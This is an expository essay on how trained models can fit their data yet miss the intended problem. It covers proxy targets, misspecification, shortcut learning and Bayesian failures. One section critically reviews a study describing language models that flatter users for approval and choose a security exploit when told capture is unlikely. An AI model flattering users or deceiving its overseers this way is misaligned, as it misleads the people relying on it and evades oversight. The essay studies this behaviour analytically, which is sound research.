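# The gap between fitting training data and modelling the intended problem

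## What it means to fit the data and to model the intended problem

Machine learning is a way of building programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer who wants software to recognise tumours or estimate a patient's risk collects cases with recorded answers, chooses a type of mathematical model with adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure that changes those numbers until the model's answers agree with the recorded ones. She then usually tests the model on cases she kept back. A model can score very well on this test and still represent a different problem from the one she intended. The difference matters most when a hospital or a car maker wants to rely on the model in conditions that the examples did not cover.

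### From the intended problem to the trained model

The *intended problem* is what the people who commission a model want it to get right, including in situations outside the data. A computer cannot work on this directly, so developers replace it with a *training task* consisting of a dataset, a label or reward for each case, and a loss. The loss is a formula that scores how far an answer is from the recorded one. Developers also choose a *model family* (or hypothesis class), which is the set of functions or probability distributions that a type of model can represent, such as all straight lines or everything that a neural network with a certain layout can compute. A training procedure searches the family for a member with low loss and returns it as the trained model.

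The gap can arise before any mathematics starts, when developers choose what to predict. A college that cares about academic success has records of who graduated, and a hospital that cares about quality of care has records of which patients came back. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the poor fit between such stand-ins and what they stand for "proxy-construct mismatch". In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a quantity to predict. The interviewees started from the data they had and weighed validity against simplicity, portability, resources and how predictable a candidate was. They sometimes replaced a target because it proved hard to predict. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it is a reason to be wary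 of a high test score, since the developers may have chosen the target partly because it was easy to predict.

More accurate labels do not always make a model fit the intended problem. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s project in which Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. The network reached an AUC of 0.86, meaning it had an 86% chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor; guessing would give 50%. A second program, which learned readable rules from the same records, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because doctors knew they were in danger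 and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. The deaths were recorded correctly, but they reflected the care each patient actually got, and the physicians wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, put the same difficulty into symbols. Let X stand for a person's recorded features, T for whether they received some intervention (1) or not (0), and Y for the recorded outcome. A model that trains on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions. The decision maker wants E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if nobody had intervened. Under two conditions there is a simple remedy, which is to train on the untreated cases only:

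E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first condition is that every kind of person sometimes went without the intervention. The second is that, among people with the same X, past decisions were unrelated to how those people would have fared without the intervention. No number of records can confirm the second condition, because it concerns how the decisions were made.

Zhang and Coston then asked eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such predictors. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models run in August 2026 produced code for the intended quantity in the child-welfare or healthcare settings. Five newer models, run in September, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of responses in a third setting, employment. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%,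 so the models could write the right code once a person had formulated the problem. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not adequately account for this.

The choice of a model family brings a different kind of loss. In the standard theory, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out for non-specialists, the *risk* R of a rule is its average loss over the whole distribution that produces the data. The shortfall of a trained model against the best possible rule then splits in two:

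R(trained) − R(best possible) = [R(trained) − R(best in family)] + [R(best in family) − R(best possible)]

The first bracket is the estimation error. It arises because the sample is finite, and for a suitable learner it shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the approximation error, which arises because the learner searches only within the family, and no amount of data reduces it. A larger family lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because a flexible family can also fit chance patterns in the sample.

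The training procedure selects one member of the family from those that fit about equally well. A learner's *inductive bias* is everything other than the data that leads it to one fitting rule rather than another. Neural networks, for instance, tend to learn simple or easily extracted features first, or to learn only those, which researchers call *simplicity bias*.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

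The word "consistent" has two technical senses, and it is easy to take either for a promise about the intended problem.

In the plainer sense, fitting the data means agreeing with every training example. In lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a hypothesis h is consistent with a training set if h(x) = c(x) for each example x, where c is the true labelling. Schapire and Chen (2018), in *COS 511*, the notes of a Princeton course, work through an example with five strings of five bits. Three are positive (01101, 11011, 11001) and two are negative (00101, 11000). Each rule in the model family labels a string positive if certain positions all hold a 1. A consistent rule can use only positions that hold a 1 in every positive string, which are the second and the fifth. Each negative string has a 0 in one of these positions, so the rule that requires a 1 in both agrees with all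 five examples, and no other rule in the family does.

However, a rule outside the family fits the five examples just as well: answer "positive" when the string contains at least three 1s. The two rules disagree on 10101, which has three 1s but a 0 in second place. The learner chooses "second and fifth" only because its family contains no counting rules. Schapire and Chen note that this notion of learning does not explicitly encourage an algorithm to generalise beyond the examples it has seen. In a rich enough family, a learner can always succeed by listing the positive examples one by one.

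The statistical sense concerns how a learning algorithm behaves as the data grow without limit. An algorithm is consistent with respect to a model family if the risk of the rule it returns converges to the risk of the best rule in that family. It is *Bayes-consistent* if the risk converges to that of the best rule of any kind, and universally Bayes-consistent if this holds for every data distribution.

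An algorithm can be consistent in one sense and not in the other, as an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf shows. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, regardless of its value. The best rule always predicts +1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, so it reproduces every training example. On a new point it is wrong whenever the copied label and the new label differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. More data does not lower this error rate. If the algorithm instead takes a majority vote among the k nearest points, and k grows with the sample size, but more slowly, it is universally Bayes-consistent, although it contradicts many of its training examples.

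Universal Bayes-consistency can be a weak guarantee, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. When the possible inputs are countable, even a learner that memorises its training data and answers 0 to everything else has this property, because in the long run it will have seen nearly every input likely to come up. The theory also contains stronger guarantees, which bound the error for a given number of examples, but these hold relative to a restricted family that somebody has to choose beforehand.

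Neither agreement with the examples nor convergence refers to the intended problem. Agreement concerns only the examples, and convergence is towards a target defined using the distribution that generates the training records, including their labels. If the labels are medical bills, a universally Bayes-consistent learner with endless data will converge on the best possible predictor of medical bills. The standard theory also assumes that new cases come from the same fixed distribution as the old ones, so it does not cover a hospital with different scanners or practices. This is a limit of the theory's scope, not a defect in the mathematics. Sterkenburg says explicitly that he is dealing with the step from data to classifier, and that problem formulation is a separate stage.

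### Three sources of the gap

One source of the gap is a *wrong training task*, where even the best possible performance on the task is not what anyone wanted. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they needed, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

*Misspecification* means that no member of the model family matches the process that generates the data, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Even with unlimited data, training can at best find the *best-fitting wrong model*, the member of the family closest to the truth on the training distribution. Statisticians call its parameter pseudo-true.

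In *underspecification*, the model family may well contain the true rule, but it also contains many others that do equally well on the training task and differ elsewhere. If a robot has always seen the same irrelevant visual cue alongside a given instruction, obeying the instruction and obeying the cue are equally good policies in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalises this situation.

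To see which policy the robot has learned, we have to pair the instruction with the wrong cue. This is a *shifted test*, which uses data that differ from the training data in a known way (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., in the literature). Developers usually run a *same-distribution test* instead, on held-back examples drawn in the same way as the training data (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data and passes a same-distribution test but fails when some incidental regularity in those data no longer holds.

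Shortcuts can arise from underspecification, as with the robot, or from a wrong training task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a network for diagnosing skin lesions. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. That judgement may have drawn on information absent from the photograph, so the best predictor for those data has to use the ink. A network that ignored it would be closer to what the clinic wants but would score worse on a test from the same distribution. By contrast, a robot that follows instructions does no worse in training than one that takes the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification is widespread and that developers had neglected it. Retraining can help distinguish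 the two cases, because a flaw that the task requires should recur each time, while one that the task merely permits may depend on the random starting point.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. It contrasts the behavioural definition above with a causal one, under which a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. The two definitions give different answers when a non-causal correlation holds in every setting anyone tests. The behavioural definition has the practical advantage that an experiment can settle whether it applies.

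### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy experiment. Half of the 4,000 training images, each 200 by 200 pixels, contained a star, and the other half contained a moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. Three properties of an image therefore predicted its class: the shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person asked to sort the images would go by shape.

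The researchers trained a fully connected network with three layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images with the same placement pattern. When the researchers scattered the stars and moons over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned location instead of shape. A network that had learned shape could have produced the same scores on the earlier images.

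A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the entire image, got 100% on both sets. Its last stage here also averaged the filters' responses over the image, which discards most of the information about position. The data were identical, so the model's structure blocked the shortcut. This does not show that the network had learned shape. The moons were still smaller in the scattered images, so a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed. Geirhos and colleagues observe that randomising the size of the objects would expose such a rule, but the test they report randomised only location. A shifted test rules out only the shortcuts that depend on a regularity it breaks.

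From the example they derive four nested sets of rules, each inside the one before.

| Set | What a rule must do to belong | A rule that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Give an answer for each image | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training data | Label the training images correctly | A lookup table that guesses on any new image |
| Rules that also pass a same-distribution test | Label new images with the same placement pattern correctly | Location, or the count of white pixels |
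| The intended rule | Keep working when location or size changes | None (this is shape) |

Ordinary practice is good at getting from the top row to the third. Developers see at once when a rule fails on the training data, and they hold back examples to catch the lookup table. They have no routine check for the step from the third row to the last. The rows also nest only because the example is a case of underspecification. With the ink on the skin lesions, the intended rule is not among the best scorers on a same-distribution test, and under misspecification it is not in the model family at all.

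Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of rule for the bottom row is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted a sensor to report which pair of opposite corners an object occupies could use the same 4,000 images, and for them location would be the intended rule and shape the shortcut. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found something similar in how researchers use the word "spurious". In practice, researchers judge a correlation by its effects on the model's behaviour, the task and broader goals, rather than by a fixed statistical property. Developers also cannot simply take human judgement as the standard, because in medicine and other safety-critical work they may be hoping to improve on it.

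The intended rule for a toy problem can be stated in a word. For most problems of interest, Geirhos and colleagues say, nobody can formalise the rule, which is why people turn to learning from examples. The developer therefore has to use examples in place of a specification, and she has no written specification to check them against. She can often write down the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which she means the system to work. This doesn't specify the rule, but it does establish which shifts the model has to handle.

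## Theory: what learning converges to when the model family excludes the truth

When the model family excludes the truth (misspecification), training can at most find the wrong model that fits best. For models that output probabilities, statisticians long ago worked out how to measure which member is closest to the truth and under what conditions learning will reach it.

### The closest member of the family

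Suppose a model with adjustable numbers θ gives each outcome y a probability p_θ(y | x) for an input x. Its *log loss* on a case is −log p_θ(y | x), which is larger the less probability the model gave to what happened. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such models, picks the θ with the smallest total log loss on the training data. Developers train most classifiers and language models with this loss, which they call cross-entropy.

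Now write p*(y | x) for the true probabilities. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth to the model is

D(p* ‖ p_θ) = E[ log p*(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x) ]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average difference between an outcome's true log probability and the log probability the model assigns it, with outcomes weighted by how often they actually occur. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on direction. If a coin lands heads 50% of the time and the model assigns heads 90%, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model assigns 50%, it is 0.37.

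The first term inside the brackets does not depend on θ, so the member with the smallest divergence also has the smallest expected log loss. As the sample grows, the average log loss on the sample approaches the expected log loss, so maximum likelihood converges to the closest member.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, credit the classical results to White and Berk. White showed in 1982 that the divergence determines where maximum likelihood converges under misspecification, and Berk had shown in 1966 that it does the same for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each member of the family a weight, and multiplies each weight by the probability that member assigned to the observed data. The rescaled weights form the posterior. Under misspecification, the posterior concentrates around the closest member, or around several if they tie.

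The expectation in the formula is over inputs that occur in the training data, so a model incurs no penalty for being wrong about other inputs.

### A straight line through a parabola

Let the truth be y = x², with measurement noise too small to matter, and let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model family consists of all straight lines with Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. The member closest to the truth is the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, which are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so its equation is y = x − 1/6.

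This line explains about 94% of the variance in y and is never off by more than 1/6 between 0 and 1. At x = 3, however, it predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9. That error is about 83 times the standard deviation of the fitted noise, which is about 0.075.

If we gather the data elsewhere on the same parabola, we get a different line.

| Where x lies in the training data | Best line | Variance explained | Prediction at x = 0 (truth: 0) | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
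|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 94% | −0.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 13/6 | 99% | −2.17 | 6.83 |
| 2 to 3 | 5x − 37/6 | 99.7% | −6.17 | 8.83 |

More data does not remove this error. With 100 points between 0 and 1, the fitted slope typically misses 1 by about 0.03, and with a million points by about 0.0003. As the data grew, an analyst would report a narrower error bar around a slope of 1, although the parabola has no single slope to estimate. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a line fitted to a quadratic curve to distinguish this kind of error from overfitting, where noise in a small sample determines much of the estimate. Misspecification error arises because the best-performing member of the model family differs from one situation to another.

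The closest wrong model can still be useful. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that for linear models with Gaussian noise, it has the smallest average squared error of any model in the family, and correctly estimates that error, on the distribution that supplied the data. If the model will be used only on inputs from 0 to 1 and errors of 1/6 are tolerable, the straight line is good enough.

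### Why good predictions do not validate a model's inner quantities

People often fit a model to interpret its parameters. A medical researcher, for example, may care less about predicting who gets cancer than about whether the coefficient for smoking is large and positive. Steinhardt notes that maximising predictive accuracy recovers the true parameter when the model family is well-specified, given enough data and some technical conditions. But a misspecified family may have no true parameter to recover.

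The problem is subtler for a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model infers but nobody observes, since it may have a real value even when the model is wrong. Steinhardt's example is an economist who records which drinks people buy (y), along with prices and facts about the buyers (x), and wants to learn how much each buyer values each drink (z). The model has the form

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x)

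Training compares only the left-hand side with the data, so z on the right can take any values that make the sum match the purchases. Those values may differ from the buyer's actual utility, even though z is labelled "utility".

Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data contain no temperatures. The fitted model may attribute the preference to a recorded feature that coincides with warm weather. It may also spread out its estimates of what people want, or assign different drinks more similar values so that random variation can change the choice. Each of these can keep the predictions good while distorting the inferred values. For example, if a café puts out parasols on hot days, the model may infer that parasols make people want cold drinks. Its sales forecasts will be accurate while the parasols appear only on hot days, but too high if the café puts them out in cold weather.

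The same difficulty affects more serious uses. The designer of a timber auction has to know what the bidders value to predict how they would bid under different rules. A developer of self-driving cars may want to infer an expert driver's goals from recorded driving. In both cases the intended problem is to infer a latent quantity, and predicting the observed behaviour is only the training task.

Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different distributions, including those that an intervention would create, though he concedes that it is less clear how to train for this, since we don't usually observe those other distributions. One reader objected that a capable learner would try curves other than a straight line and soon find the quadratic. That is a fair reply about the parabola, where the misfit is visible in the data, but it is less persuasive about the drinks,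 where a richer family could match the purchases perfectly with many different assignments of z. Another reader observed that a well-specified model can also mislead when data are limited, and D'Amour and colleagues give an example with an epidemic model whose family is correct.

### Misspecification that tests of fit cannot detect

It is easy to see that the straight line is the wrong model. It runs too low at both ends of the interval and too high in the middle, so a plot of its errors shows a clear curve. Some misspecified models produce no such pattern in their errors.

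*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, uses a deliberately strong definition of a well-specified model. The model's family must contain the process that generates the data, including the hidden variables and the causal structure. A model can therefore match the distribution of the observations, pass every available test of fit, and still be misspecified.

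Suppose x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and it causes y, which equals x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A rival model reverses the causation, so that y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and x equals half of y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. The two models imply exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of passively collected data can distinguish them. Both predict that y averages 2 among cases where x is observed to be 2. If someone sets x to 2, y will still average 2, but the rival model predicts an average of 0. Under a narrower definition of misspecification, which considers only the distribution of the data, the rival model is well specified and the problem is called underspecification instead. Under either definition, only an intervention or outside knowledge of the mechanism can show which model is right.

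Cruz-Martinez and colleagues sort misspecification into four kinds according to where it enters:

- *Structural*: the theory leaves something out or has the wrong relationships or causes, like the straight line or the reversed model above.
- *Numerical*: a computation approximates what nobody can calculate exactly, for instance by simulating on a coarse grid.
- *Distributional*: the statistical assumptions are wrong, as when an analyst assumes Gaussian noise but large errors are more common than that.
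- *Observational*: the instrument or the way of selecting cases distorts the data.

Structural errors are often hard to diagnose, because a model may appear to fit while encoding the wrong physics.

The review recommends combining several kinds of test. In a classifier two-sample test, an analyst trains a classifier to distinguish real data from data the model generates. If the classifier beats chance, the model is detectably wrong. In a closure test, she generates artificial data from a known law and checks whether her method recovers it. The closure test is only as good as her assumptions about the law, so it falls short when the physics is largely unknown.

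She can also split the data along a meaningful boundary instead of at random. If we hold back a random tenth of the parabola's points between 0 and 1, the line does as well on them as on the rest. But a line fitted only to the points below 0.5 does badly on those above, predicting 0.46 at x = 1, where the truth is 1. Cosmologists make a similar comparison when they fit a model to radiation from the early universe and use it to predict how fast the universe expands today. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and physicists still debate whether the cause is new physics or an uncontrolled measurement error.

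As that dispute illustrates, researchers can rarely tell from a failed test which part of the analysis is wrong. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the cause turned out to be faulty timing equipment. Passing a test also leaves uncertainty, and Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correctly specified.

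### When Bayesian learning misses the best member

Classical theorems guarantee, under certain conditions, that learning will find the member of the model family closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen found a simple regression problem in which Bayesian learning fails to find it.

In the experiment, a computer generates each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it draws x uniformly between −1 and 1 and sets y to Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, it records x = 0 and y = 0. The learner's family contains polynomials of increasing degree, up to 50 in one version, each with noise of the same size at every x. The true curve, y = 0, belongs to the family. Only the assumption about noise is wrong, since half the points have none. The member of the family closest to the truth is the flat line y = 0 with half the noise variance of the noisy points. The prior gives the simplest models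 substantial weight.

The tails points hurt the learner, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. With them included, the posterior shifted to more and more complex models as the sample grew, and these models predicted y poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner on the heads points alone, it did very well.

This happens because Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts of all members, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and the average need not resemble any single member. Here, wiggly curves that all pass near zero at x = 0 but disagree elsewhere average to a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide away from it. This forecast matches the real pattern of noise better than any single member can, so its log loss is lower than that of the best member. The predictions of y suffer, because wiggly curves are bad estimates of a flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen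 therefore say that standard Bayesian learning is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. It is a problem for someone who chose log loss as a means to accurate predictions of y.

Their remedy is to reduce the influence of the data by an exponent η, called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 the learner never moves from its prior. The difficulty is to choose η. The usual Bayesian criterion scores each η by how well the averaged forecast predicts each data point from the points before it, and it tends to pick values close to 1, because the averaged forecast is what looks deceptively good. The proposed method, SafeBayes, swaps the order of the logarithm and the average:

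ordinary score: Σ_i −log E_θ[ p_θ(y_i | x_i) ]

SafeBayes score: Σ_i E_θ[ −log p_θ(y_i | x_i) ]

The SafeBayes score is the expected loss from drawing one member at random from the posterior and predicting with it alone. It is much higher than the ordinary score when the posterior spreads over members that disagree, so minimising it favours values of η that keep the posterior concentrated. In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and performed very well. SafeBayes was also competitive with ordinary Bayesian learning when the model family was correct.

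The evidence for the failure comes from simulations. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that such failures can occur, but in a much more artificial classification problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single large model instead of a growing series, ordinary Bayesian learning eventually recovered, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would need. They leave open how often anything similar happens with real data. SafeBayes also can't go beyond the model family, so on the parabola it can at best return a straight line.

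### Learners that create their own data

So far the data have not depended on the learner's beliefs. But a company that sets prices, or an AI agent that chooses its own actions, partly determines which data it sees. Which wrong model fits best depends on where the data lie, so the learner's behaviour affects which model it learns, and that model then affects its behaviour.

Esponda and Pouzo study where this loop can settle. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is the best one given its belief, and that belief is confined to the models in its family that best fit, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the data the agents' strategies produce. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. However, behaviour need not converge, and perfectly optimising agents cannot reach some of these equilibria.

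One of their set-ups, based on a story told by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, concerns an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two scores are actually independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and feedback has no effect. The instructor does not know about regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. She believes the second score equals the first plus an effect of her feedback plus noise. She wants high second scores but dislikes lying, and her dislike of criticising a good performance or praising a bad one is proportional to the score's distance from zero.

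Suppose the penalty for lying is twice the score's distance from 0, and she starts by criticising every score below 0 and praising every score above it. The students she criticises average −0.80 at first and 0 afterwards, so criticism seems to add 0.80. Those she praises fall from an average of 0.80 to 0, so praise seems to take away 0.80. The apparent gain from criticising instead of praising is 1.60, which outweighs the penalty for any score below 0.80, so she starts to criticise mildly good performances as well. This changes who is in each group, which changes her estimates and therefore her cut-off. The cut-off settles at about 0.88, where she criticises 81% of performances and believes that criticism adds 0.33 and praise takes away 1.43.

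More years of teaching will not correct her, because both estimates match the average change she sees after each kind of feedback. Her data are also varied, since she keeps using both praise and criticism. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this separates misspecification from the more familiar case of an agent who stays wrong because experimenting is costly. If the instructor assigned praise and criticism at random, she would find that neither had an effect, but her beliefs give her no reason to try this.

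### Does the theory apply to language models?

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to large language models. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and strategic deception are rational behaviour for a model with a misspecified view of the world, and they call these failures "structural necessities".

In their model of sycophancy, an agent can either flatter a user or correct him, and each answer wins approval with some fixed probability. The agent's model family has a single parameter θ. It assumes that flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which both usually succeed. If the agent flatters in a share π of cases, and the true approval rates are p_S for flattery and p_H for honesty, the best-fitting value is

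θ = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent flatters whenever θ exceeds 1/2. Suppose honesty wins approval 90% of the time and flattery 70%. An agent that always flatters estimates θ at 0.7, infers that honesty would win approval only 30% of the time, and keeps flattering. Even if it answers honestly one time in five, θ is 0.58, so it estimates honesty's approval rate at 42% despite having observed 90%. An agent that starts out honest stays honest. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if and only if it wins approval more than half the time and flattery wins it less than half the time.

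The mathematics follows from the assumptions, but Xu and colleagues' comparison with a "perfectly specified" agent overstates the role of misspecification. That agent knows both approval rates from the start. An agent with a separate parameter for each rate could also keep flattering if it had never tried honesty, because it would have no data about honesty.

The larger problem is that Xu and colleagues assume the one-parameter family and do not measure it in any language model. They also liken the agent's two steps, estimating how approval works and then choosing the best answer, to model-based reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training they want to explain, usually adjusts a model's behaviour directly in response to reward and need not involve any estimate like θ.

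Their experiments do not fill the gap. In the sycophancy experiment, six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chose repeatedly between agreeing with a false statement and correcting it. Their instructions were to maximise a user satisfaction score. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each prompt listed the last ten choices and scores. As the theory predicts, the models were reliably honest when only honesty usually scored well, behaved variably when both answers usually did, and switched back and forth most when neither did.

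Simpler explanations predict much the same pattern. A rule that repeats whatever just succeeded and switches after a failure will also switch most when both answers usually fail. When both usually succeed, a model that has agreed ten times in a row has no honest answer left in its prompt for comparison, so it can keep agreeing even if it can tell honesty from flattery. The variation Xu and colleagues report for this case also combines settings where honesty earns more reward with settings where flattery does, and even a perfectly informed agent would behave differently across those settings.

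The deception experiment is an even weaker test of misspecification. The models chose between a safe report worth 10 points and an exploit worth 100 points if it succeeded and −100 if security caught it, so the exploit has the higher expected score only when the chance of being caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues wrote the supposed beliefs into the instructions, telling the "overconfident" agent that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept choosing the exploit almost every time, even as capture became certain. A "pessimistic" agent, told that the risk was above 90%, almost never tried the exploit, even when there was no risk. These results show that the models followed their instructions over the evidence, but not that a language model's own family of beliefs excludes the truth, or that developers could build safe beliefs into a model's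 architecture, as Xu and colleagues propose.

An experiment could distinguish this theory from the alternatives. The experimenter could give a model a history of 80 flattering answers, 70% of them approved, and 20 honest answers, 90% of them approved, and ask it to estimate both approval rates. A model with the one-parameter belief would estimate the approval rate for honesty at about 42%, while a model that had only lacked data before would estimate it at about 90%.

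## Theory: what a model family can represent, extrapolate and guarantee

When a model family excludes the true function, one remedy is to use a larger family. Quadratic curves would have fitted the parabola exactly, and a neural network can approximate almost any curve. But choosing among the members of a larger family takes more data, and even a very large family has a structure that affects how the trained model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

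### Three parts of a model's error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a trained model's shortfall against the best possible rule into three parts:

R(trained) − R(best possible) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error comes from the limits of the family and estimation error from the finite sample. Optimisation error comes from stopping training before it finds the member of the family with the lowest loss on the sample. Accepting some optimisation error can be sensible when computing time is scarcer than examples. A crude procedure that adjusts the model after each example can then end with a lower total error than a precise one, because it gets through more examples in the same time.

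Suppose an analyst measures the parabola y = x² at n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and fits a polynomial by least squares. Least squares has an exact solution, so the optimisation error is zero. The approximation error, which is the average squared gap between the parabola and the best polynomial of the chosen degree, is about 0.0056 for straight lines and zero for polynomials of degree two or higher. The estimation error is the noise variance, 0.25, times the number of coefficients, divided by n.

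| Points | Total error, straight line | Total error, quadratic | Total error, ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.125 |
| 45 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| 450 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

With 20 points, the straight line predicts better than the quadratic, although only the quadratic family contains the true function. Their errors are equal at 45 points, and with more data the line's error cannot fall below 0.0056.

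This trade-off is a tendency, and large neural networks often avoid it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that for some networks used in practice, the classical bounds are so loose that learning should be impossible, though they do not prove this. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) adds that the trade-off does not follow from the decomposition, although people often present it that way.

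A larger family can also contain more rules that fit the training data, and a test on data from the same distribution may not reveal this. The five labelled strings from the Princeton course illustrate the effect. There are 32 strings of five bits, and the original family has 32 rules, one for each set of positions that must all hold a 1. Only one of these rules fits the five examples. If the family instead contains every possible labelling of the 32 strings, 2²⁷ rules fit, or about 134 million, because the 27 unlabelled strings can take any labels. For any unlabelled string, exactly half of these rules give the label "positive".

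*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information a learner needs besides the data. This inductive bias is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule drawn from a stated distribution performs well enough on new cases. If all 134 million rules are equally likely and only one is right, the learner needs 27 bits. With the original family it needs none, because the designer supplied the information by choosing the family.

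However, the designer may have chosen a poor family. If the true rule is "at least three 1s", every rule in the original family mislabels at least 10 of the 32 strings. No amount of data can produce a good rule from a family that contains none, as Baxter (2000) notes in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*.

### What universal approximation promises

Neural networks have a reputation for being able to learn anything, which rests partly on *universal approximation* theorems. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) states the standard version, which it credits to Cybenko and Hornik. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then some network g satisfies

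|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it. Training failed to find one in an experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026). The true rule was y = x², with some noise, and the training inputs lay between 1 and 2. The researchers gave the models the logarithms of x and y, which turns the rule into a straight line, log y = 2 log x. Least squares found the line and was off by 3.2% on inputs from 2 to 10. A neural network can easily represent a straight line, but the one they trained was off by 83.3% on the same inputs.

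The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside K. Suppose a network follows the parabola closely between 0 and 1, and we add a unit that outputs 500,000 × max(0, x − 1). This unit outputs zero between 0 and 1, so the enlarged network fits equally well there, but its prediction at x = 3 is a million higher. Both networks satisfy the theorem. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* concludes that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data", but the theorem doesn't establish this. A network's behaviour outside the data depends on its structure and on how training sets its weights.

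Aguilar and colleagues show how much the structure matters by training a network to learn sin(x) from inputs between −π and π. When the network received x itself, its error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as its inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, because sin(x) and cos(x) repeat and the training range already covered all their values.

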